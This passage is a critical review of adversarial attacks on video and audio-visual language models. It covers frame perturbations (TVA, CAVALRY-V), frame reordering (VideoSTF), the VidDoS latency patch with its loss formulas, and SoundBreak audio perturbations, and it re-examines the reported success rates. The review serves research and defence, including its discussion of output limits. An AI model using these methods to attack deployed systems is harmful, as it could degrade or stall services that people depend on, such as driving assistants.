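The case for using the contrastive loss in both directions rests on the experiments, in which the two-way loss did better than a one-way loss. A second theorem is meant to show why both directions are needed, but its proof leaves out some terms. According to Lu and colleagues, the version that starts from the original frames pushes an altered frame only away from its own original, while the reverse version also pulls it towards other frames. Their proof differentiates only the term for frame i, but altered frame i also appears in the denominators of the terms for all the other frames. With those terms included, both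 versions pull the altered frame towards other frames and differ only in how they weight them.

### How well does TVA work on video language models?

The table gives attack success rates for TVA and two simpler attacks that use the same encoders. I-FGSM is essentially projected gradient descent. MI-FGSM adds momentum, as TVA does, so each step also uses earlier gradients. MVBench has 20 kinds of video question, and the SEED-Bench tests cover three.

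| Target and encoder | Benchmark | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, LanguageBind | MVBench | 29.5% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| Video-LLaVA, LanguageBind | SEED-Bench | 33.3% | 3.8% | 53.9% |
| VideoChat2, Q-Former | SEED-Bench | 45.3% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, SigLIP | MVBench | 33.7% | 51.5% | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, SigLIP | SEED-Bench | 36.9% | 59.1% | 61.4% |

TVA has a large lead only on Video-LLaVA. On the other two models, it is 1.2 to 2.3 points ahead of MI-FGSM. The 2.3-point gap on SEED-Bench comes from five more wrong answers among the 184 questions that LLaVA-NeXT originally got right.

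One possible reason is that SigLIP encodes each frame separately, while LanguageBind combines information across frames, so there is more for TVA to disturb through its losses between frames. If so, the result would be evidence that TVA exploits temporal information.

The MI-FGSM results on Video-LLaVA look unreliable. Momentum raised the success rate on LLaVA-NeXT by 18 to 22 points, yet the reported rate on Video-LLaVA drops from 33.3% to 3.8% with momentum. On MVBench, 17 of the 20 MI-FGSM rates for Video-LLaVA are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if they were calculated over all 200 questions in each task. The other attacks' rates fit counts over only the questions that Video-LLaVA originally answered correctly. Without a reliable MI-FGSM result for this model, we can't tell how much of TVA's lead over I-FGSM comes from momentum.

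Lu and colleagues also tested two commercial models, using perturbations computed on SigLIP and limited to 16 levels. On questions about recognising actions, the success rate was 48.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5 mini. They give no rate for a simpler attack on these models, so it is again unknown how much the losses between frames contributed.

### What does each loss contribute?

Lu and colleagues tested the losses separately only on temporal action detection, the task of finding when actions begin and end in a long video. The models for this task contain no language model. Their average precision was about 50 on clean videos, and stronger attacks lower it more.

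| Losses | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 10.98 | 9.93 |
| Embedding and temporal consistency | 9.90 | 9.07 |
| Embedding and contrastive | 4.00 | 1.42 |
| All three | 3.32 | 1.23 |

Removing the contrastive loss from the full attack raises precision by 6.6 points without momentum and 7.8 with it. Removing the temporal consistency loss raises precision by only 0.7 points without momentum and 0.2 with it. The 0.2-point difference may be due to chance, because when Lu and colleagues repeated the full attack with momentum on a subset of the videos, using different random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.3.

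Most of the added effect comes from the contrastive loss, which doesn't depend on order. It compares every frame with every other frame regardless of position, so shuffling a given set of frame features would leave its value unchanged. The contrastive loss does need several different frames, so TVA is more than an image attack repeated many times. But the loss that explicitly targets the sequence adds little, even on a task about timing.

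### An attack on moving regions

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reports a much larger gain from a temporal loss. Its attack, STCA, alters driving videos in two stages. The first perturbs detected objects, such as cars, in 60 selected frames. The second perturbs the areas where these objects' outlines change between neighbouring frames, and tries to make the features of those frames less alike. On 800 videos, adding the second stage raised the success rate from 32.6% to 71% on Video-LLaVA and from 45% to 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. On Dolphins, a model trained for driving, the rate hardly changed (46.9% and 46.2%).

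The second stage adds more perturbation, and a standard measure of similarity to the original video falls from 0.93 to 0.82. It also runs 20 more steps and uses a different surrogate, LanguageBind, which is Video-LLaVA's own encoder. Any of these changes could raise the success rate even if motion played no part. A fair comparison would apply the same extra perturbation to regions that don't move, but Bin Jahlan and colleagues didn't test this.

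Their definition of success is also loose. An attack succeeds if the descriptions before and after it share less than half of their combined vocabulary. "The cook adds garlic to the pan" and "Someone puts garlic in the pan" have nine different words between them and share three, so they would count as a success even though both are correct.

### Should a perturbation follow the motion?

TVA tries to make neighbouring frames less alike, while the developers of CAVALRY-V present consistency between frames as an advantage. Zhang and colleagues measure it with a score called normalized flow consistency:

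NFC = 1 − ‖W(δₜ₋₁) − δₜ‖ / ‖δₜ‖

Here δₜ is the perturbation of frame t, and W shifts the previous frame's perturbation to follow the motion in the picture. If the hand in the cooking clip moves ten pixels to the right and its perturbation moves with it unchanged, the two terms cancel and the score is 1. If the two perturbations are unrelated but equally large, their difference is about 1.41 times as large as either, and the score is about −0.41.

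CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, uniform noise −0.53, AnyAttack −4.07 and GCMA −5.99. The noise score is close to what unrelated patterns should give. The two lowest scores are harder to explain, because the score can't fall below −1 when the perturbation is the same size in both frames. A score of −4.07 requires the earlier perturbation to be at least four times as large as the later one. So for at least some pairs of frames, the score must mostly reflect changes in the perturbation's size rather than a failure to follow motion.

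CAVALRY-V's high score doesn't show that the generator learned anything about motion. The generator processes each frame separately, and because it is convolutional, the pattern it adds to an object tends to move with the object. A score from before the generator was trained on videos would show whether that training made a difference, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

A high score may help a perturbation go unnoticed, since patterns that are unrelated from one frame to the next can flicker. It should have much less effect on the model, because the score compares neighbouring frames in the file, about a thirtieth of a second apart, whereas the models sample frames half a second to two seconds apart. AnyAttack also lowered the seven models' benchmark scores about 70% as much as CAVALRY-V did, despite its score of −4.07.

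Other results suggest that an attack doesn't need to use motion. X-Transfer's single fixed pattern had almost four fifths of CAVALRY-V's effect. In experiments on I2V-MLLM, Huang and colleagues found that copying the pattern unchanged worked better than shifting it with the motion. They also found that perturbations computed on image models transferred better than those computed on video models, though the losses also differed. The attack in *VidDoS* (2026), which makes models write at great length, puts the same patch in the same place in every frame.

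### Changing only the order of the frames

The clearest evidence that the sequence of frames affects these models comes from an experiment that added no pixel noise. In *VideoSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) duplicated, deleted, replaced, shuffled or reversed some or all of the frames sampled from videos. They then measured how often ten models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, repeated a run of five tokens within a description. On unaltered videos, the rate already ranged from 3% to 91% depending on the model. For Qwen3-VL, the altered sequences increased the rate by 67% to 108% relative to its value on unaltered videos.

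The content of the frames can't fully explain the increase in repetition. When Cao and colleagues replaced two of 32 frames with frames from another video, LLaVA-Video's repetition rate rose from 8% to 17%. Blurring the same two frames, covering parts of them or adding noise changed the rate by at most 2 percentage points. Across eight kinds of alteration, the increase in repetition correlated strongly (0.81) with the change in similarity between neighbouring frames.

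Reversing the whole video had less effect than these local changes, although it changes the order of events the most. When the video plays backwards, the garlic leaves the pan before the onions do, but every frame still has the same neighbours. The models seem to react to sudden jumps between frames more than to the direction in which the video plays.

Cao and colleagues also used these changes as an attack, with success rates of up to 98% on videos whose descriptions had not repeated themselves before. They allowed up to 30 random attempts per video, which makes success much more likely. If each attempt had a 3% chance of working, at least one of 30 independent attempts would succeed 60% of the time. Reversal allows only one attempt, which partly explains why it was the weakest attack.

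A model can repeat itself without answering wrongly, and most of the repetition was mild. Cao and colleagues grouped the clips by whether LLaVA-Video's description repeated itself, and the model answered 86.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly for one group and 83.6% for the other. The experiment shows that disturbing the sequence can degrade a model's writing, but not that it makes the model misunderstand what happened.

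### Do questions about time suffer more?

If an attack mainly disturbed motion and order, it should lower scores most on questions about them. MMBench-Video, the benchmark used for CAVALRY-V, has a separate score for temporal reasoning. The table compares the fall in this score with the fall in the overall score.

| Model | Temporal reasoning, clean | Temporal reasoning, attacked | Fall | Fall in overall score |
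|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.38 | 1.30 | 6% | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.17 | 1.03 | 12% | 14% |
| Aria | 1.48 | 1.36 | 8% | 6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.35 | 1.21 | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.33 | 1.13 | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.63 | 1.33 | 18% | 10% |

InternVL2.5's score fell more in perception, from 1.67 to 1.46, than in temporal reasoning, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell less in perception, from 1.93 to 1.73, than in temporal reasoning.

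The InternVL2.5 result deserves more weight because the two commercial models were probably tested on only 30 temporal-reasoning questions. Their scores in that category are all multiples of 1/30, after rounding. If so, GPT-4.1 mini's fall of 0.30 is nine points in total, equivalent to three answers going from full marks to zero. The five open models together lost 7% in temporal reasoning and 9% overall, so the attack did not damage their answers about time more than their answers in general.

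X-Transfer applies the same pattern to every frame, yet it lowered the temporal-reasoning scores of the five open models by a total of 0.53 points, slightly more than CAVALRY-V's 0.48. On InternVL2.5, it lowered the score to 1.24, compared with 1.30 for CAVALRY-V. CAVALRY-V's training on videos was meant to make its perturbations coherent over time, but it gave no advantage in this comparison.

Even this category doesn't test motion and order directly. Its questions cover causes, what would have happened otherwise and what will happen next. A model could answer "What will the cook probably do after chopping the garlic?" from one frame of a chopping board and some knowledge of cooking.

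### Do the benchmarks need more than one frame?

Many other video questions can also be answered from a single frame. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2023), Jie Lei, Tamara Berg and Mohit Bansal showed that a model trained on single frames could match or beat models trained on several frames at once on popular tests. One example of the questions Huang and colleagues used for I2V-MLLM is "What is the man doing?", and one clear frame is enough to give the answer, "eat". An attack that disturbs only the order of the frames will appear to fail on such questions even if it works perfectly, while an attack that damages every frame will do well.

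Lu and colleagues cite this bias as a reason for using MVBench, whose questions emphasise features such as the direction of movement and the order of actions. On Video-LLaVA, TVA succeeded on 79% of questions about fine-grained actions and 68% of those about how people interact with objects. It succeeded on only 18% of questions about the direction of movement and 19% of those about the number of actions. At first sight, this suggests that the attack does little to disrupt the model's understanding of motion.

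The low rate for direction probably has another cause. Video-LLaVA apparently couldn't judge direction even before the attacks. Nearly all the attacks' success rates on that task are multiples of 2%, which fits a model that originally got 50 of the 200 questions right, the same as guessing among four options. If the model chose its answers without using the video, altering the video would change few of them.

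LLaVA-NeXT did better on the clean videos, with about 79 correct answers on direction. TVA made 61 of them wrong, and MI-FGSM, which has no loss between frames, made 59 wrong. Damage to the separate frames is evidently enough to ruin answers about movement, perhaps because a model that can't recognise an object can't follow it from frame to frame. A drop in accuracy on questions about time is therefore weak evidence that an attack exploits time. It would be better evidence if the model still described each frame correctly after an attack but put the events in the wrong order, which none of these experiments tested for.

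## Does averaging over frames protect the model?

Averaging over many frames could protect a video model from small disturbances, because a change to one frame makes up only a small part of the average. In *VidDoS* (March 2026), Tang, Dai and colleagues give this dilution as a reason why attacks designed for still images fail on video. They propose putting a visible patch in the corner of every frame instead.

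Suppose a model samples 16 frames of the cooking clip and averages their features. If an attack shifts the features of one frame by a distance d, the average moves by d/16. If it shifts all 16 frames by d, the result depends on the directions:

unrelated directions: √16 × d / 16 = d/4, approximately

one shared direction: 16 × d / 16 = d

Averaging over frames doesn't protect the model against shifts in a shared direction. It helps when the shifts are unrelated, because they partly cancel and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of frames.

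Every frame has the same weight in the average, so an attacker who computes the gradient through the average gets the same direction in the feature space of each frame. The gradient is 16 times smaller than without averaging, but projected gradient descent uses only its sign, so the pixels move just as far. Averaging should therefore help mainly when the attacker alters few frames or computes the noise for each frame separately.

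Many current models don't average over the whole clip. Qwen3-VL merges frames in pairs, so two unrelated shifts of size d still move the pair's average by about 0.7d. Video-ChatGPT does average over time, but FMM-Attack still succeeded against it with faint noise.

### How VidDoS works

VidDoS slows a model down by making it write hundreds of tokens in reply to a yes-or-no question such as "Does this scenario require a manual takeover?" The attacker has the model's weights but wants a single pattern that works on any video, because computing new noise for every clip would be too slow for a live camera.

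The pattern is a square patch that replaces the bottom-right corner of every frame. Tang and colleagues describe the change as bounded and inconspicuous, but the patch replaces the original pixels outright and can take any valid colour, so people could see it. Three losses shape it, and the attacker tries to make their weighted sum as small as possible:

target loss = weighted average of −log P(next token of the target text)

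short-answer penalty = P("Yes") + P("No") + P(end marker), at the first token

stopping penalty = average of −log(1 − P(end marker)), over the first K tokens

The target text is a long, repetitive string, and the target loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write it. This loss gives more weight to the first K tokens, because a model that has started on the long text tends to continue it. The stopping penalty falls from 2.3 to 0.01 as the probability of the end marker falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

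The attacker averages the losses over many training videos and adjusts the patch with projected gradient descent. After that, attacking a new video only requires pasting in the patch.

### How much longer do the answers take?

Tang and colleagues tested three open models on two driving-video datasets, BDDX and D²-City, and on VideoSimpleQA, a set of general questions that they converted to yes-or-no form. They cut off every answer at 512 tokens. The last column below is the attacked time divided by the clean time.

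| Videos | Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, attacked | Seconds, clean | Seconds, attacked | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 | 9.38 | 8× |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 | 15.57 | 97× |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 | 11.47 | 30× |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 3.0 | 163.8 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 7× |
| D²-City | Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0 | 254.8 | 0.73 | 10.66 | 15× |
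| D²-City | Video-LLaVA-7B | 2.0 | 233.6 | 0.38 | 6.64 | 17× |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 89.4 | 352.2 | 2.72 | 9.69 | 4× |
| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.0 | 169.6 | 1.22 | 6.86 | 6× |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA-7B | 30.7 | 462.6 | 1.05 | 12.67 | 12× |

Tang and colleagues report a slowdown of more than 15 times in their abstract, but this figure treats added seconds as a ratio. On BDDX, the attack increased Qwen3-VL's running time from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds. They report the 15.4-second increase as a factor of about 15, but the ratio of the two times is about 97. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figure of 15.

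The same model slowed down by a factor of 97 on one set of driving videos and 15 on the other. A formula from the survey explains most of this gap:

total slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Here A is the factor by which the attack lengthens one stage of the work, and f is that stage's normal share of the running time. Each extra token took Qwen3-VL about 0.039 seconds on both sets of videos, so its usual two tokens should take about 0.08 seconds. That is half of the normal running time on BDDX (0.16 seconds) but only a ninth of it on D²-City (0.73 seconds), where the model spent longer on everything else. Lengthening the output by the same factor therefore raises the ratio less on D²-City.

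The headline increase in tokens, more than 205 times, depends just as much on the length of the normal answer. It comes from Video-LLaVA on BDDX, where the output grew from 2 tokens to 411. On VideoSimpleQA, the same model produced even more tokens under attack, but its normal answers had 31 tokens, so the ratio was only 15. With a normal answer of 2 tokens and a limit of 512, no attack could exceed a factor of 256. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the limit, the reported factor largely reflects how the operator configured the model.

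At least one of the clean times is also doubtful. With random noise, Qwen3-VL took 3.56 seconds on VideoSimpleQA, which Tang and colleagues list as 0.09 seconds faster than its time without noise. The clean time in that run must therefore have been 3.65 seconds, three times the 1.22 seconds in the table. Compared with that time, the attack didn't double the running time.

### Why does a patch work better than faint noise?

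Tang and colleagues varied the attack on Qwen3-VL with BDDX videos. The default attack uses 16 frames and a 96-by-96-pixel patch.

| Version of the attack | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Default | 172.6 |
| Faint noise added instead of a patch | 2.0 |
| Patch at a random position | 104.2 |
| Patch of 48 × 48 pixels | 94.5 |
| Patch of 224 × 224 pixels | 307.8 |
| 8 frames | 371.4 |
| Target loss only | 58.2 |
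| No short-answer penalty | 134.7 |
| No stopping penalty | 169.2 |

Faint noise had no effect: the model answered in two tokens, as it normally does. Averaging over frames is a poor explanation for why the noise and the patch had different effects. If the noise was the same in every frame, as the patch was, it should have shifted the features of neighbouring frames in similar directions and survived averaging as well as the patch did.

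A simpler explanation is that a patch can change pixels more than noise can. If noise is limited to 8 levels, it can change a colour value by at most 8, while a patch can change it by up to 255. Tang and colleagues don't give the limit they used for the noise. A patch also puts identical pixels into every video, whereas noise is added to the existing pixels, so the same pattern gives different results on a dark car and a bright sky. This makes it harder to find one noise pattern that works on every video.

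Pooling within a frame may even favour the patch. In Qwen3-VL, a 96 by 96 pixel patch can fill nine visual tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, and pooling over small blocks doesn't blend those nine with the rest of the frame. If a model averaged all 448 tokens of a frame instead, the patch would make up only 2% of the result and would be diluted more than noise that covers the whole frame.

The effect of the frame count is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model with only 8 frames relies more heavily on the patch. However, for the same model and videos, they report 395 tokens in the main experiment, 173 in this one, and 487 in a test of sampling temperature, but don't explain the differences. The gap between 371 and 173 tokens could therefore come from differences between training runs. Fewer frames also don't seem to make Qwen3-VL more repetitive in general. Cao and colleagues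 found repeated phrases in 8% of its descriptions of unaltered videos with 8 frames, and in 13% with 16.

How much each loss contributes is uncertain for the same reason. The short-answer penalty appears to matter more than the stopping penalty, which added only three tokens. This makes sense because the short-answer penalty already includes the end marker at the first token, where a model trained to answer briefly is most likely to stop.

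### Faint noise can also make answers longer

Gao, Gu and colleagues had already lengthened answers by adding faint noise to video in *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024). They computed the noise separately for each video over 1,000 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. One loss lowers the probability of the end marker, a second makes the model less certain about every token, and a third makes the features of the eight sampled frames less alike.

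On short clips, the attack raised the average answer length from 14 to 166 tokens for VideoChat-2, from 77 to 263 for Video-Vicuna and from 60 to 180 for Video-LLaMA. VideoChat-2's time per answer rose from 5 to 36 seconds. Random noise changed the lengths by at most about four tokens. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers may not apply to current ones. Still, the experiment shows that processing several frames doesn't in principle block this kind of attack.

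Tang and colleagues compared VidDoS with the still-image version of this attack, but not with the video version. Their adaptation of the still-image version performed almost the same as random noise. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video on VideoSimpleQA, for example, both produced answers averaging 96.25 tokens. An optimised attack should beat random noise, so the adaptation may have been weak. In the same study, NICGSlowDown, an older attack on image captioning, added at most five tokens to any model's answers, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it raised Video-LLaMA's answers from 60 to 173 tokens.

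Gao and colleagues also built videos from eight frames that they had attacked separately. Averaging should weaken this version most, because the changes aren't coordinated across frames. VideoChat-2 still produced 105 tokens, more than seven times its normal length. Computing the noise for all eight frames together, with the same losses, increased the output to 134 tokens. Replacing one of those losses with the one that makes frames less alike increased it to 166.

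That last gain is hard to explain with the dilution argument. Pushing frames apart moves their features in different directions, and a plain average would partly cancel those changes. But VideoChat-2 uses a Q-Former, whose learned queries can pick out differences between frames that an average would hide. Whether noise survives depends on how a model combines its frames, and "temporal pooling" covers several quite different methods.

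VideoChat-2 wrote much more as the noise got stronger, from 27 tokens with a limit of 2 levels to 42 with 4, 166 with 8 and 450 with 16. BLIP-2, an image model, went from 9 tokens to 92 with a limit of only 2. This fits the idea that a video model resists very faint noise better than an image model, but the two models differ in many other ways. Because 4 levels and 8 levels can give very different results, the failed noise in the VidDoS ablation is hard to judge without knowing its limit.

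For wrong answers, though, the evidence suggests that averaging over frames doesn't protect the model. Zhang and colleagues changed pixel values by at most one level and could still replace the content of many videos for Qwen3-VL, while attacks under the same limit almost never worked on still images. The images and videos came from different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. X-Transfer's fixed pattern also showed that noise can cause wrong answers without being recomputed for every video.

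Pooling therefore doesn't stop faint noise in general. It might stop a single noise pattern from making answers longer on every video. Tang and colleagues tested that case, but they used one model and didn't separate the effect of pooling from the weakness of the noise.

### Does one patch work on every video?

Tang and colleagues trained a patch for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on BDDX and tested it on the other two datasets. With the patch, the model generated 512 tokens on BDDX, the maximum, and 487 on D²-City, which also contains driving videos. It generated 63 on VideoSimpleQA. In their main experiment, the model generated 89 tokens on unaltered VideoSimpleQA videos, so there is no sign that the patch lengthened those answers.

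VidDoS suggests that the patch had adapted to dashboards and road surfaces. But the questions changed along with the videos, and either change could have broken the attack. Research on still images gives some reason to think the change of videos is the more likely cause. In *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), noise computed with one prompt still made Qwen2.5-VL-3B write 563 tokens in reply to a related prompt, about eight times the normal length. A test could separate the two causes by asking the driving questions about other kinds of video, and other questions about the driving videos.

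The paper also doesn't report testing a patch on any model other than the one it was trained on. "Universal" here means that one patch works on many similar videos for one model whose weights the attacker has.

### When does a slow answer become dangerous?

Tang and colleagues also simulated a car that asks a video language model whether the driver should take over. The system sends the most recent frames at regular intervals and can't begin a new request until the previous answer is complete. A slow answer therefore delays those after it:

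delay = time for this answer + max(0, previous delay − interval)

If the system sends a request every second and each attacked answer takes 15.57 seconds, the first answer arrives 15.57 seconds after its request, the second 30.14 seconds after and the third 44.71 seconds after. At the normal 0.16 seconds per answer, no backlog forms.

The simulation counts a safety violation when the delay leaves the driver less than 2.72 seconds to take control, a figure from a review of 129 studies. If the model and driver had ten seconds in total, the model would have to answer within 7.28 seconds, and even its first answer under attack would come too late.

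This calculation assumes a badly protected car that discards no outdated requests, has no time limit and doesn't alert the driver when an answer fails to arrive. The attacker must also get the patch into every frame. The experiments added it digitally, after the normal preprocessing of the video, and nobody showed that a camera would capture a printed patch well enough for the attack to work. The simulation measures delays, but whether a car would crash depends on what it does while it waits. Gu and colleagues make the same point about attacks on running time in general, since a system that stops safely when an answer is late would lose availability but avoid a collision.

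### What would a limit on output length prevent?

Limiting output tokens works without detecting the attack. At 0.039 seconds per token, a limit of ten tokens would keep Qwen3-VL's answer time on BDDX to about half a second, even with the patch in place. In the driving simulation with one request per second, the backlog would disappear.

The car still wouldn't get a usable answer, because the patch makes the model begin the long text instead of saying yes or no. With the limit, the model fails quickly instead of answering late, and the car can detect the failure and alert the driver. The limit doesn't cap the time the model needs to read the video, so an operator has to restrict the number and size of the frames separately.

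Choosing a limit is harder for a service that takes all kinds of questions. Gao and colleagues argue that length limits aren't a workable defence because users need answers of very different lengths. In their example, an image model describes the same photograph in 10 tokens when asked for one sentence and in 223 when asked for details. Answers to their attacked videos averaged 166 to 263 tokens, so a limit high enough for detailed descriptions would let most of this extra text through.

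Their objection is strongest against a single token limit for all requests. An operator can instead allow ten tokens for a yes-or-no question and several hundred for a detailed description. Attackers who write their own questions could request a long description and would have little use for a patch. VidDoS matters more when the attacker controls only the video and someone else asks the question, and in that case the operator can often set a tight limit in advance.

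## Can altered sound alone mislead a model that watches and listens?

The attacks described so far alter the video frames. Many recent models also process the soundtrack, which attackers can alter too, but which also gives the model more evidence. If someone altered only the sound of the cooking clip, the frames would still show garlic going into the pan, and a model that weighed sound and frames well should still answer "garlic".

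In *SoundBreak* (January 2026), Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues at Virginia Tech changed only the sound and made a model fail on 96% of the questions it had answered correctly. This result comes from one model and one dataset. On two newer models, their attacks succeeded on about 5% of questions.

### How sound reaches the language model

An audio-visual model first converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. Qwen3-Omni uses 128 bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025). An audio encoder turns the grid into features, and a projector turns these into audio tokens. The audio and vision encoders run in parallel and don't exchange information at this stage.

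The audio and visual tokens then enter the language model in one sequence. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a paper on shortening such sequences, gives the order for Qwen2.5-Omni:

[V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂, …, V_T, A_T]

Here V₁ and A₁ are the visual and audio tokens from the first two seconds, V₂ and A₂ are those from the next two, and so on. The cooking clip would have 30 such pairs. Qwen3-Omni instead matches the tokens by their time in the video, without fixed two-second blocks.

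The streams mix through attention. In each layer of the language model, every token takes in a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. The answer comes last, so it can draw on both the frames and the sound. False sound can affect the answer directly, or through later tokens that have taken in information from the sound. None of these designs has a separate part that compares the two streams, so the language model has to learn any such comparison in training.

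### Seven attacks through the soundtrack

*SoundBreak* mainly targets VideoLLaMA2, a 2024 model that connects a CLIP vision encoder and a BEATs audio encoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model. The attacker has VideoLLaMA2's weights and computes a universal perturbation, a ten-second sound that repeats until the video ends. It would play six times in the cooking clip. Training starts from a recording of bells because Hussain and colleagues found that this made the result sound more natural on its own.

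They tried six losses. The attacker makes each one as small as possible:

output loss = log P(correct answer)

audio-feature loss = average cos(original, altered), after the projector

visual-attention loss = total attention to visual tokens

audio-attention loss = −(total attention to audio tokens)

random-attention loss = distance between the model's attention and a random pattern

hidden-state loss = average cos(original, altered), over all layers and tokens

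The seventh attack adds all six terms with equal weights, but they don't have equal influence because a sum of attention over many layers and tokens can be much larger than a cosine.

The perturbation limit is loose. Waveform values run from −1 to 1, and the tested limits of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 are 15% to 50% of that range. The usual limit for pixels is about 6% of their range. At a limit of 1.0, the added sound can be as loud as the file allows.

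Hussain and colleagues trained the attacks in the table on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. They also tested the attacks on Music-AVQA, which has questions about musical performances, and on AVSD, where the model describes people at home. The last column compares the energy of the original sound with that of the added sound.

| Loss | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Original relative to added sound |
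|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10.3% | 10.7% | 50.4% | −11.5 dB |
| Audio features | 89.1% | 12.9% | 57.0% | −1.8 dB |
| Visual attention | 18.7% | 7.9% | 49.3% | −1.0 dB |
| Audio attention | 56.2% | 9.8% | 43.9% | 0.3 dB |
| Random attention | 17.2% | 9.8% | 45.7% | 0.1 dB |
| Hidden states | 15.1% | 10.3% | 41.5% | 0.6 dB |
| All six | 96.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% | −6.2 dB |

The combined attack lowered VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%, far below chance. Always picking the same option should also score higher, so the model may often not have named any of the options.

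Loudness alone can't explain the effect, because the output loss produced the loudest sound relative to the original but the fewest wrong answers on AVQA. The match between the training and test videos mattered more. An audio-feature attack trained on Music-AVQA succeeded on 89.1% of Music-AVQA questions but 2.3% of AVQA questions.

The AVSD results are harder to interpret because a language model judged the descriptions. A hidden-state attack trained on Music-AVQA succeeded on 2.2% of AVQA questions but was counted as successful on 21.9% of AVSD descriptions. Some of the 42% to 60% in the table therefore probably comes from cases where the judge's verdict would have changed anyway.

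Some results for the weaker attacks also contradict each other. If the visual-attention attack had turned 18.7% of the correct answers on AVQA into wrong ones, accuracy could have been at most 82%, but the paper lists 92%. The success rates and accuracies of the two strongest attacks are consistent.

### Does longer training help more than extra data?

The output loss looks weak in the table, but Hussain and colleagues also trained it for different lengths of time and on different amounts of data:

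| Training examples | Steps | Success on AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 64.1% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.0% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.3% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 78.8% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.2% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.9% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 73.6% |

At every data size with more than one run, more optimisation steps made the attack much stronger. Adding data had no consistent effect. After 200,000 steps, the attack succeeded on 64.1% of questions with 1,000 examples, 78.8% with 10,000 and 1.9% with 20,000. These results support the paper's conclusion that longer optimisation helps more than extra data. The individual rates are less reliable, because Hussain and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the random starting point.

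The table also weakens their conclusion that attacks on the audio encoder are the strongest. The 10.3% for the output loss in the main comparison matches the run with 2,000 examples, which did worse than several shorter runs. With 500,000 steps, the output loss reached 93.2%, higher than the 89.1% for audio features. The main comparison may therefore show only which loss works quickly.

### Does the altered sound work on other models?

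Hussain and colleagues tested transfer with the output loss. The rows give the model on which they computed the perturbation.

| Computed on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |

They conclude that the attacks transfer poorly, but the perturbations barely worked even on the models they were computed on. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the sound computed on VideoLLaMA2 did almost as well as one computed with full access to Qwen2.5-Omni. A fair test of transfer would use a perturbation that succeeds on its own model, such as the one that reached 93.2%. The low rates on the Qwen models don't prove that those models are robust, since attacks using the same loss reached only 2% on VideoLLaMA2 in the shorter runs.

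For the audio-feature loss, the paper reports how similar the altered features were to the originals, but not how many answers changed on the Qwen models. Cosine similarity fell to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.74 on Qwen2.5-Omni's and 0.93 on Qwen3-Omni's, even though the attacker had full access to each. The newer encoders seem harder to disturb with this method.

A test on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, suggests that some transfer occurs. The audio-feature perturbation from VideoLLaMA2 raised Whisper's word error rate by 96 percentage points, while the visual-attention perturbation raised it by 10. Hussain and colleagues attribute Whisper's errors mainly to the amount of distortion, but these two sounds differ by less than one decibel. The audio-feature attack probably produced patterns that also disturb Whisper's encoder.

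### Would a person hear the change?

The decibel figures are scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratios, which compare two waveforms after correcting for overall volume:

ratio = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the original / energy of the added sound)

At 0 dB, the added sound and the original have equal energy. The added sound has about four times the energy of the original at −6.2 dB, the value for the 96% attack, and 14 times the energy of the original at −11.5 dB.

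Hussain and colleagues describe some of their attacks as having low perceptual distortion. They base this partly on applying LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, to spectrograms. The audio-feature attack scores 0.08, where 0 means identical. However, LPIPS was designed for images, and they ran no listening test. Even their quietest perturbations have nearly as much energy as the original soundtrack, so most people would hear them. A listener might still mistake a sound derived from bells for background music.

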